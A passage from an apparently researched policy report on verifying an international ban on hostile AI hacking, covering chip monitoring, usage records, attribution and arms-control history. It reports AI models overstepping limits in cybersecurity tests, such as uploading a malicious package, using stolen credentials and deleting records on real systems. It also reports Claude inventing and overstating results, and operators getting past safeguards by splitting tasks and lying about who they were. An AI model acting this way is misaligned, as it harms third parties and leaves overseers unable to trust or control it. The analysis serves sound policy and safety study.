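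*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that Calif found the flaws in August through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted cybersecurity models. OpenAI and others verified the discovery. The companies tried to keep the flaws secret until the patches were ready on 21 October, but did not fully succeed. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out, and *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw such attempts. The mass hacking many people feared largely did not happen.

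OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). The dates are consistent with this, since Calif's discovery came about two months before the attempt Amazon recorded. But attackers still had a few days when most website owners could not protect themselves.

Calif's work would be lawful under every version of the clause. Anyone can run PHP on their own computer and attack it there, and Calif told the people responsible for repairing it. A quantity test would have been useless, because exploits for only two flaws threatened most of the web. A simple rule against keeping flaws secret would have been harmful, because Calif and its partners had good reason to keep these from the public for about two months, so the rule should depend on whether the software's maker knows about the flaw.

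Attackers who used the same flaws to enter other people's servers would break the intrusion ban if they used AI and acted for a government. An attacker who got in and only looked around might not have broken the disruption ban. There was also no public indication of whether criminals, spies or curious researchers made the early attempts on PHP, so investigators could not yet have applied a purpose test to them.

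The case also shows how AI can make a list of bugs that a government already holds dangerous. An agency that listed the PHP bugs in 2024 would have had a list of apparently harmless mistakes. By August 2026, the same list could have given it the material for an attack on most of the web. Rules on stocks of exploits would need to cover known bugs that a current model can turn into exploits, and the parties would have to keep testing whether new models can exploit the bugs on old lists.

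### Code in a foreign power grid

Suppose an AI agent working for one government enters the office network of a power company in another country while the two countries are at peace. The agent moves on to the computers that control substations, leaves a small program there and stops. The power stays on, and an engineer finds the program two years later.

Under the intrusion ban, the government broke its promise when the agent entered the office network. Under the disruption ban, the government would probably say that it was collecting information, which purpose (d) permits. Paragraph 2 then requires investigators to compare that claim with what the program could do. The claim does not fit a program that could open circuit breakers, but it is unclear whether it fits one that only gave its owner a way back in. The protected-systems ban has the same difficulty, since the government could deny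 any plan to disrupt the grid.

The parties could settle most such cases in advance by agreeing that unauthorised access to the controls of a protected system is never consistent with collecting information. Once investigators knew which government was responsible, the engineer's discovery would be enough to establish a breach, without proof of what that government planned to do. A spy could still read the power company's email, provided the agent stayed out of the control system.

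Some governments would resist this rule because they want to be able to shut down an enemy's grid in wartime and need to prepare. They might be more willing to accept it if AI agents become able to break in within hours of receiving an order. But governments would then have less reason to place code in advance, so the rule would apply to fewer of them.

### When nobody meant to attack

The clause is hardest to apply to an intrusion that no person intended. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during four cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a piece of secret information hidden on a fictional company's network. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

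Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the invented company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. The model wrote a malicious program with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the real public library for Python software. The program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems.

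The other three tests went wrong in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

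The tests meet one of the two conditions in paragraph 2 and fail the other. The people who ran them had a permitted purpose, to measure what the models could do, but the authorisation and targets did not fit that purpose because the real targets had not given permission. Under a literal reading of the intrusion ban, these tests would count as hostile operations, although nobody at Anthropic or Irregular, the company that built the test environments, wanted to attack anyone. The clearest violation of the disruption ban would be Opus 4.7's deletion of records.

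A ban might instead consider what the model intended, though evidence of intent is hard to interpret. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. By September, it instead described the models' reasoning as biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, and their behaviour as reckless.

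The new assessment relied partly on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the task. It became much less likely to continue when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

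Anthropic needed weeks to revise its view, even with full access to its own models. Foreign investigators would have much less access, so a treaty should not depend on what a model believed. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly argues that, under American law, whether an agent understood that it was acting on real systems may affect judgements about supervision and foreseeable harm, but does not by itself settle legal intent. Cohen and colleagues add that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

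Another option is to judge an operation by its effects and ignore intent. International Law Blog (2026) argues that international courts have long assessed the use of force by objective facts more than by a state's motives. Judging by effects would make the rule easier to apply, but it would treat a badly configured test the same as deliberate sabotage, and a government might then retaliate for an accident.

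Paragraph 5 instead adds a duty of care, which a party can breach without intending any attack. American law already has a rule about recklessness, but it fits these tests badly because it requires a person to intentionally enter a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage as a result. Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors could use it against a company that switches off a model's safeguards and leaves it a route to the internet. They cite the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across the internet in 1988. Lin explains that Morris wanted the program to spread to each computer once, but an error made it copy itself repeatedly and crash them. Morris meant to enter other people's computers, but Anthropic's staff did not. The duty in paragraph 5 therefore applies to unauthorised entry itself, even if nobody intended it.

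It would probably cover all four incidents. Anthropic lists precautions that could have prevented them or made them less likely, such as checking every route to the internet before the tests, monitoring the tests as they ran and reviewing the records more thoroughly. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models could attack. These are ordinary precautions for a company that has told a powerful model to break into computers and removed its usual safeguards. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a human monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene.

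Reasonable care also depends on what people could have foreseen. In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A tester who deliberately connects a model to the internet has more reason to expect trouble than one who believes it is isolated. Legal experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect that more frequent incidents will make it easier to argue that a company should have foreseen the next one.

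A government could abuse the duty of care by presenting a deliberate attack as a failed test, because carelessness would presumably carry a lighter penalty. The agent's targets and functions would provide some evidence against that claim. An agent that gets into a few unrelated companies' networks looks like an accident, but one that goes directly to a rival's grid controls does not.

The duty could also require the responsible party to warn victims, preserve the records and let outsiders examine them. Anthropic identified the first three incidents on 24 July, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It later agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its staff and to records of the tests. A government hiding an attack would find it much harder to comply, because a complete record would include the instructions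 it gave the agent.

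## Which chemical checks fail for AI cyber capability, and what could replace them?

OPCW inspectors compare a government's declarations with things they can count, measure or sample. Inspectors for a ban on hostile AI hacking would have far fewer such things to examine, because the ban would mostly cover software.

Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Verification in Cyberspace*, sort arms control checks into four kinds: locating items, counting them, measuring whether a property exceeds a limit, and tracing trade in them. They think measurement suits computer networks best, but inspectors would have to measure the power, cables and traffic around the software.

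Rowe, Garfinkel and colleagues, mostly at the US Naval Postgraduate School, are more hopeful. They argue in *Challenges in Monitoring Cyberarms Compliance* that a serious cyberweapons programme leaves traces on its disks and in network traffic. Both works predate AI agents that could carry out a long intrusion by themselves.

### Declared quantities

Inspectors can compare a chemical factory's purchases, sales and stock, but copying a program uses up no materials. A government that declared 200 exploits could keep a second set on another disk without creating a discrepancy in its supply records. The number declared would also be a poor measure of the government's strength because, as Borghard and Lonergan (2018) point out in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, some cyber weapons work only against one particular system.

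A government could describe each exploit so that inspectors would recognise copies, but that would destroy the exploits' value. If it declared a flaw in a widely used router, every other member could repair its own routers and use the flaw to attack countries that were slower to repair theirs. Declaring a stockpile of mustard agent also gives up a secret, but it doesn't make the agent any less poisonous.

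*Resistance Is Not Futile* (Rogers, 2010), a US Air War College paper opposing a cyber arms treaty, predicts that governments would make token disclosures. They could reveal tools that no longer work and classify the rest as spying equipment outside the treaty. Rogers also warns that members would borrow ideas from each other's declarations, so monitoring might start an arms race.

The closest substitute is for governments to declare resources that nobody can copy, such as computer chips, electricity supply and staff. These declarations would show roughly how much a government could do, but not which exploits it holds.

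### Production sites

An office that writes exploits looks like any other office because it needs only desks, computers and an internet connection, whereas a chemical weapons factory needs reactors, sealed rooms and deliveries.

Reinhold and Reuter suggest measuring such a site from outside. Inspectors could record its electricity use, cooling, network capacity, links to other networks and number of maintenance staff. Most data centres already log the technical figures, which are hard to fake. A sudden rise could alert other governments to a new cyber unit. In 2013, the American security company Mandiant cited expanded network capacity to support its case that a Chinese army unit had been hacking American companies.

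The same figures would fit a new national centre for defending hospitals. Any limit based on them would also go out of date. Reinhold and Reuter give the example of a 10-kilowatt cap on a site's power supply, which would allow far more computing as chips improved over several years.

Rowe and colleagues argued that cyberweapons were no longer the work of small groups, because attackers needed a large organisation to find flaws, gain access and hide what they were doing. AI has probably weakened this argument. If a model can take over a hardened test network for $168, a small team can do work that used to need a big one. But the model needs chips, which inspectors can find more easily than a few programmers.

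### Inspecting a computer

In the inspection Rowe and colleagues describe, inspectors would start the suspect computer from their own read-only disk, which would hold automatic search programs. A device called a write-blocker would stop them from planting anything, and the host would lend them the passwords they needed. As in a chemical inspection, the host could declare some areas off limits.

The search programs would look for signs of concealment and of attack work. Rowe and colleagues tried a simple version on 325 Windows drives collected around the world. Their program scored files for features such as double file extensions and strange characters in names. Several drives stood out, and most of them turned out to be suspicious. The analysis took a few seconds per drive.

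These results are encouraging for searches of captured computers, but the computers of a government expecting an inspection would be harder to search. The government could give its files ordinary names, move them to another building, or store them in what Reinhold and Reuter call hidden volumes, which are encrypted areas that look like empty disk space to anyone without the password.

Even an honest search might reveal little about whether a state is complying, because offices that defend networks and offices that attack them use the same tools. Both kinds of office have working exploits, remote-control programs and automatic tools for finding flaws. Reinhold and Reuter conclude that finding such tools does not prove a violation.

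Rowe and colleagues reply that chemical inspectors faced the same problem. In the 1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq found airlocks in buildings supposedly used for food production. The closest equivalent to those airlocks on a computer is probably information about a target. A defensive office would normally have its own government's network plans and permission to test those networks, but it would need to explain why it also had detailed maps of a foreign power grid's controls.

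Inspectors would first have to find the right computer. Borghard and Lonergan note that people can write malicious software almost anywhere, so a thorough inspection would require access to all of a government's networks. That access would also reveal the networks' weaknesses to the inspectors. Managed access would not help much, because the owner of an encrypted file generally has to decrypt it to show that it isn't an exploit.

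Governments could instead spy on each other to check compliance, as they did with satellites during the Cold War. But while a satellite can take photographs from a distance, seeing what is on a network requires breaking into it. Borghard and Lonergan warn that the government being watched might mistake the break-in for preparation for an attack. The break-in would also violate a ban on all unauthorised intrusion.

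### Sampling

A chemist can identify sarin in a sample without learning anything else about the factory. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a similar check on nuclear missiles. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz think no equivalent check exists for AI, because research into how models work internally cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

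An inspector could test how well a model hacks, but a high score would show only the model's ability, not its intended use. Sampling the data that a government used to retrain the model would reveal more about that use. Plans of a foreign dam in the data would be suspicious, while ordinary security textbooks would not.

The inspector would also need to know that the tested model was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running the tests in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. The inspector would see the results but not the model, and the owner would not see the inspector's test data. Simple versions looked feasible to them at the time, but they doubted existing chips could resist a determined government.

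### Supervised destruction

Deleting a file is easier to reverse than burning nerve agent. Rogers asks how anyone could prove that a deleted file was gone, and notes that its owner could slightly alter a copy and reuse it. An AI agent could also find the same flaw again.

The best substitute is to repair the flaw that an exploit uses. If a government reports a flaw in mail software to the maker and the maker fixes it, every copy of the exploit stops working on updated servers, including hidden copies that inspectors would otherwise need to find. But the government also loses any spying that depended on the flaw, so it has a strong reason to refuse.

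Attackers can study a published fix to discover the flaw it repairs, which puts users at risk until they receive the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI, using GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had published security fixes but not yet sent them to users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A government that wanted to disarm by getting flaws repaired would have to help software makers deliver the fixes quickly, or criminals could use them to build attacks.

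Chemical checks can still work on chips, because inspectors can watch a government destroy them and track how many it buys afterwards. But the same chips can be used to run hospital software and design medicines, so few governments would agree to destroy them.

### Proof of use

Investigators have a better chance of detecting a cyberweapon after an attack. Rowe and colleagues point out that a cyberweapon must have a significant effect to be useful, and that the effect should be easy to see. This holds for a blackout or a wiped network, but not for spying.

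Investigators need reliable records to work out what happened. Reinhold and Reuter recommend logs in which each new entry depends mathematically on the ones before it. Changing an old entry then breaks every later one, so the change is obvious. But these logs can't recover an event that was never recorded.

Network monitors can recognise many attacks on known flaws from the traffic the attacks produce. They generally cannot recognise attacks on flaws that are still unknown to defenders (zero-days), but they may be able to find those attacks in stored traffic once the flaw becomes known. This could take years. Reinhold and Reuter cite a RAND study that put the average life of a zero-day exploit at 6.9 years.

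Rowe and colleagues wanted an international organisation to monitor traffic where it enters each country's important networks. Analysts could check whether the victims of an attack had a political connection, and decoy websites could attract attackers. They also expected governments to test weapons on real targets first, because simulations were too unrealistic. They cited the 2007 attacks on Estonia as a test before the 2008 attacks on Georgia. Such tests are probably a weaker warning sign now that governments can rehearse on realistic test networks.

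The table summarises the comparison. It includes the identification of attackers, which has problems of its own.

| Chemical check | Why it fails or weakens for software | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Declared quantities | Copies are free, and describing an exploit ruins it | Declared chips, power and staff |
| Production sites | An exploit team works in an ordinary office | Measurements of power, cooling and network capacity |
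| On-site inspection | Defenders and attackers have the same tools | Searches for data about foreign targets |
| Sampling | A test shows what a model can do, not its owner's plans | Sealed model tests and checks of training data |
| Supervised destruction | Nobody can prove that no copy remains | Repair of the flaw |
| Proof of use | Spying has little visible effect, and intruders can alter records | Tamper-evident logs and stored traffic |
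| Identification of the user | Attackers work through other people's computers | Company records and independent investigation |

### What inspectors could learn from chips

The largest AI models run on expensive chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity, which gives inspectors some of the physical evidence that ordinary software lacks. The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Declarations from the American and Chinese governments could therefore cover about four-fifths of it.

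Scher and Thiergart examine how governments could check where chips are, whether anyone is using them for a very large training run, and whether a tested model is genuine. To check location, inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras, which needs no new technology. Servers in known places could also check a chip's position by sending it signals and timing the replies, because a distant chip cannot reply as fast as a near one. But each chip would need a secret key to prove its identity, and a government that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

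*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on what the chips do, starting with an account of how their time is used. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose its owner declares that a training run used 5 million and customers used 2 million. Inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, only 200,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, far too few for another large training run.

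Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat them all. One uses security features in the chips to record what they run. Another uses devices that intercept data passing between chips, and a third uses sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

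Most of the technical methods were not ready when the two reports appeared.

| Method | What it could confirm | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Declared chips are still in place | Possible at once if governments allow access |
| Location signals | A chip is roughly where its owner reported | Needs chips that resist tampering |
| Power sensors and repeated work | Declared work accounts for the chips' time | Unsolved technical problems |
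| Chip logs and network taps | Which models and data the chips used | Unsolved technical and security problems |
| Sealed model tests | The tested model is the one in use | Simple versions feasible, but perhaps not secure against states |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Potentially any violation | Little preparation, but uncertain results |

Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They expected most other methods to need years of research.

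### Why a chip's location does not reveal its purpose

Two customers could rent identical chips in the same data centre and run the same model, one to test a bank's defences with its permission and the other to break into a foreign power company. An inspector could confirm the number of chips, their location and their power use without learning which customer was the attacker. Baker and colleagues acknowledge "a large leap" from finding a data centre to determining how its owner uses it. They add that checks on public AI products would miss private ones set up for cyberattacks.

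Intrusions also need far less computing than the work Baker and colleagues' scheme covers, which occupies thousands of chips for months. If an hour on one chip costs $3 and the whole $168 for a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run was spent on chips, the attack took 56 chip-hours. The 200,000 unexplained chip-hours in the example above would be enough for about 3,500 such attacks. The price of a chip-hour varies, but no plausible price would make these attacks visible in a large data centre's accounts of chip use.

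One of Scher and Thiergart's more promising ideas is to restrict how much data can move in and out of groups of perhaps 128 chips. The chips could then answer users' questions but could not join a large training run. This leaves a similar gap, because an AI hacking agent is a trained model answering requests, and the restriction would do nothing to stop it.

Baker and colleagues think only chip logs and network taps might work for small-scale uses, because these could fall within the sensors' margin of error and a secret project with few staff would be less likely to produce a whistleblower. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, inside one secure data centre and monitoring everything the model does there. This would give inspectors the evidence they needed, as long as no copy had left the building. With either approach, somebody would have to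 examine what users asked the model to do.

### Usage records and the 2025 espionage campaign

AI companies already examine such requests, and Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows how much they can learn from them. In mid-September 2025 the company detected what it called a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a few of the intrusions succeeded.

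The operators chose the targets and built a system that divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, that looked legitimate on their own. They also told Claude that they worked for real cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. These tactics worked until the sustained activity exposed them. Anthropic then took ten days to map the campaign, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went.

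Anthropic estimated from the volume and speed of the requests that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. At its busiest, Claude received several requests per second, too many for a person to type. The operators stepped in for important decisions, such as approving an attack or choosing which data to take. In one example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours searching a database and copying its contents, while a human spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

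These records are good evidence against the claim that this was defensive testing. A real tester would have had permission from each organisation, which Anthropic or an investigator could check by asking. Testers also have little reason to sort a client's data by its intelligence value, as Claude did with the stolen data for the attackers. The attackers also apparently passed their access to other teams for longer-term use.

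The sorting also suggests spying rather than sabotage, and a victim might struggle to establish this from its own network logs. On these facts, the campaign would break the illustrative clause if the clause banned all intrusion, but probably not if it banned only disruption. That conclusion would be provisional, because Anthropic could not see what the other teams did with the access unless they also used Claude.

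The records were not fully reliable, because Claude often overstated its success and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. An investigator who relied only on its reports might count intrusions that never happened, so the victims' logs would still be necessary. Anthropic's report also does not explain how the company linked the group to the Chinese state. Other governments would need to see the evidence for that link before accepting it, and a treaty could not depend on one American company's claims.

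### When companies cannot or will not share records

Usage records include customers' private messages, medical questions and unpublished software, which few customers would want foreign inspectors to read. Reinhold and Reuter suggest limiting network records to details such as the sender, recipient, time and amount of data. Inspectors could also store only the part of an internet address that identifies the network, not the individual computer.

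Disclosing only metadata protects users but removes much of the evidence of purpose, because a hired tester's metadata would look similar to a spy's. A narrower search of the full records might work better. After an attack on a hospital, for example, investigators could ask AI companies whether any account had sent commands to the hospital's servers that week. The companies would hand over only the matching records. Tamper-evident logs would make it harder for them to alter those records without detection.

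The method depends on a company answering truthfully. A government that runs a model on its own computers controls the records and can keep them secret. Such a government is also the user a treaty would most need to monitor. Other governments would have to rely on spies and whistleblowers unless they had chip logs or network taps that the government running the model could not disable.

Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of training models to refuse tasks that would violate international agreements. This could discourage some misuse, but the operators in Anthropic's case got past similar training by lying about who they were. A government that trained its own model could also leave out the refusals.

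### The open-weight lag

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without creating records at an AI company. The best open models are weaker than the best closed ones, so attackers who avoid company records give up some ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

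Other estimates are similar or shorter. An earlier comparison by Britain's AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, so its figure does not necessarily conflict with Epoch AI's. For general ability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. General ability is a poor substitute for hacking ability, so the cyber estimates are more useful here.

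A half-year lag gives defenders some time to repair software with the help of stronger closed models, but it leaves almost no time to negotiate a treaty. If the lag stays the same, by about mid-2027 people will be able to download a model that can solve AISI's Zero Energy range. An agreement that relied on company records would then miss attacks at that level.

Open models are already useful to attackers. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's Firefox experiment supports their finding about the model's ability. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate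 Moot*, agreed with the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that governments could no longer keep powerful hacking abilities out of malicious hands.

Running a large open model still takes expensive hardware, which many users rent. Cloud companies could record who rents their chips and hand over the relevant records after an attack. They would usually know less than an AI company about what the customer did, and an intelligence agency could avoid the records by buying its own chips. But the records might make it harder for criminals and smaller governments to stay hidden.

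### Who carried out the attack?

Investigators could attribute the chlorine cylinders dropped on Syrian towns to the only side that had helicopters. Hackers rarely leave such a simple clue, because they can route their commands through the computers of an uninvolved company in another country, and because intelligence agencies and criminals often use the same tools.

Investigators usually trace the computers used in an attack first, then try to connect them with a known group. Reused code, rented servers and the hours the hackers were active can help. To show that a government gave the orders, investigators may need intercepted messages or a spy's report. Security companies and intelligence agencies do most of this work, and governments decide what to announce. In February 2018, for example, Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, a destructive program that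 had spread from Ukraine the year before. They published little of their evidence, and Russia denied responsibility.

The attacks on Georgia in August 2008 show that strong evidence of who was behind a cyberattack can still fall short of the legal standard. The attacks coincided with Russia's invasion and consisted mostly of overwhelming government and news websites, which made it harder for Georgians to find out what was happening. Investigators combined traffic records from several countries and found strong circumstantial evidence of involvement from inside Russia. But none of the attacking machines belonged to the Russian government or military, and Rowe and colleagues judged that the attribution did not meet the standards of international law.

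AI could make attribution harder by removing the habits that give attackers away. An agent can work at any hour and write new code for each target, and two unrelated groups that use the same open model may look alike to investigators. But attackers who use a commercial model leave records with the company that made it, which earlier hacking groups did not. AI will probably help investigators most in identifying careless attackers and least in identifying governments that run their own models.

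Rowe and colleagues suggested that governments could put hidden digital signatures in their attacks, so that they could prove later who was responsible. This might help in a declared war, when an army wants its enemy to know who disabled a system. A government that was breaking a treaty would leave the signature out, so a missing signature would not prove that a government was innocent.

### An independent body and its standard of proof

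The lack of a trusted investigator has led to several proposals for an international one. In 2017 Microsoft called for an independent organisation that would investigate attacks by governments and publish its evidence, and compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The same year, *Stateless Attribution*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of independent experts, which governments could not join.

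Leaving governments out would make the findings more credible to countries that distrust the United States, Russia or China, but investigators would lose access to secret intelligence and any legal power to demand records. A treaty body could have such powers, but member countries might try to block findings against themselves. The OPCW's experience in Syria suggests giving the body a permanent mandate that no single country can veto, and letting it publish the reasons for its findings.

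Such a body would have to persuade governments that differ widely in their ability to check its work. Borghard and Lonergan note that a state which detects a violation has to convince the treaty's other members. The body would also have to work quickly, because a punishment that comes years after an attack is less of a deterrent. It would therefore need agreements in advance about which logs companies and governments must keep and how quickly they must hand them over.

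It would also need a standard of proof. The OPCW's team for Syria names attackers when it has "reasonable grounds" to do so. The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, has required "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges. But it has allowed more use of circumstantial evidence when the accused state controls the place where direct evidence would be. That allowance would matter in hacking cases, because the best records are often on the suspect's computers.

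A single overall verdict could hide weak steps in the reasoning. Suppose investigators are 90 per cent sure of each of four steps, given the ones before it: that they have found the right computers, that they know which group used them, that a government directed the group, and that the government intended sabotage. They can be only about 66 per cent sure of the whole accusation. Investigators can seldom put exact numbers on such judgements, but the body should report its confidence in each step separately. On the last step, Rogers notes that identifying the source of an attack does not always reveal the intention behind it.

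The standard of proof could also depend on the finding's consequences. Reasonable grounds might be enough to name a suspected government and require it to preserve its records and answer questions. Sanctions should need stronger evidence, including evidence of purpose, because a mistake could mean punishing a country for a criminal gang's attack or a badly configured test.

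## Is a purpose-based ban worth having if it cannot be verified?

A government that runs an AI model on its own computers could probably break a ban on hostile hacking without any inspector noticing. Governments have accepted unverified bans before, in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972. Both are still in force, and governments have violated both.

### A ban on use from 1925

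The Geneva Protocol is barely a page long, partly because its drafters gave up on a more ambitious plan. Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, recounts that the United States proposed a ban on poison gas exports at a conference on the arms trade. An American delegate, Theodore Burton, recognised that this would require distinguishing gases for war from gases for industry. Other delegates objected that countries with a chemical industry could still arm themselves, while countries without one could not. Nearly everyone agreed that trade controls were of little value unless governments also gave up gas warfare. The delegates therefore dropped the controls and banned the use of gas in war, and Poland persuaded them to include germ warfare.

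The promise applied only between members, so it did not protect colonies, rebels or countries that had not joined. Many governments also reserved the right to retaliate, so NTI describes the Protocol as effectively a no-first-use agreement.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol did little for victims who could not retaliate. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935. Japan had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, and its army used chemical weapons in China more than 2,000 times, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Grunden and Tuovinen, 2025). Japan also attacked Chinese civilians with germs. The Protocol may even have encouraged this, because Shiro Ishii, the army doctor behind Japan's biological weapons programme, argued that governments would not have banned such weapons unless the weapons had great potential.

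The main powers in Europe did not use gas against each other's armies in the Second World War. Brown and Friedman attribute this mostly to President Franklin Roosevelt's threat of "retaliation in kind and in full measure" and to the Axis powers' mistaken belief that the Allies had better chemical weapons.

### The Soviet Union's secret germ programme

The BWC looks much stronger on paper because it covers possession and has a purpose test. Britain's draft had also included on-site verification and a ban on research. American and Soviet negotiators removed both, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a statement submitted to the US Congress.

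At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme grew to 40 to 50 research and production sites, including at least seven reserve factories that together could have started making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. Grunden and Tuovinen write that as many as 60,000 people worked on it under the pretext of making antibiotics and other medical and veterinary products. Those are permitted purposes, so outsiders could not show a violation without seeing what went on inside.

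An accident nearly exposed the programme. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax through a badly maintained air filter, and at least 68 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated livestock feed and refused to let Western observers investigate. American and Russian scientists established only in 1992 that the victims had inhaled the anthrax.

By then the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory, who fled to Britain in October 1989, had revealed far more. American and British officials then pressed Moscow as many as 15 times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, and Russia agreed to open its military sites, but talks on access ended in 1996 without success. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

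The lack of inspections also made it harder for the United States to prove it was keeping its own promises. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, but American agencies continued to feed Soviet intelligence false reports of a secret one until 1971. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* suggests that this deception may have strengthened Soviet suspicions, though Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that it did not influence the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. If Soviet leaders believed the reports, inspectors could have shown them that the American programme was over.

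### Why the BWC still has no inspectors

Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added verification to the BWC. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would expose companies' secrets.

Members also disagree about what inspectors should look for. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, Littlewood and Lentzos (2024) report that Russia wants lists of germs and equipment, as well as counts of material. Most Western members object that the treaty bans purposes, not particular items or amounts. Counting would also be a poor test because a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample. Negotiators of a cyber ban could easily have the same argument about software.

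A working group has been discussing ways to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention since 2023. In November 2024 the United States and six other members suggested an organisation whose staff would make familiarisation visits to laboratories handling the most dangerous germs. After a session in August 2026, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that the group had five negotiating days left and that members were still divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. The final session opened on 7 December. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, members were trying to agree on recommendations for a review conference in 2027 and were still discussing stronger verification.

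### Brown and Friedman's argument about usefulness

Supporters of a cyber treaty often point out that governments banned biological weapons even though nobody could verify the ban. Brown and Friedman examined this comparison in 2014 and concluded that governments gave up chemical and biological weapons mainly because the weapons were not very useful.

Their evidence includes a count of the states that possessed each kind of weapon between 1945 and 2000, based on data from Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang. The biggest falls came immediately after the biological and chemical treaties opened for signature, in 1972 and 1993. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons had no such effect. About half a dozen countries, including Australia, Sweden and West Germany, also ended their chemical programmes in 1974, soon after the biological treaty opened, although no treaty yet required them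 to.

Brown and Friedman list several military reasons to give up these weapons. They are expensive to store safely, and wind or sunlight can ruin an attack. Some germs can spread back to the attacker's own side. A country with nuclear weapons also has a more frightening way to retaliate. Brown and Friedman conclude that governments will sign a treaty that lacks effective verification, and that verification may not be the main reason they comply with one.

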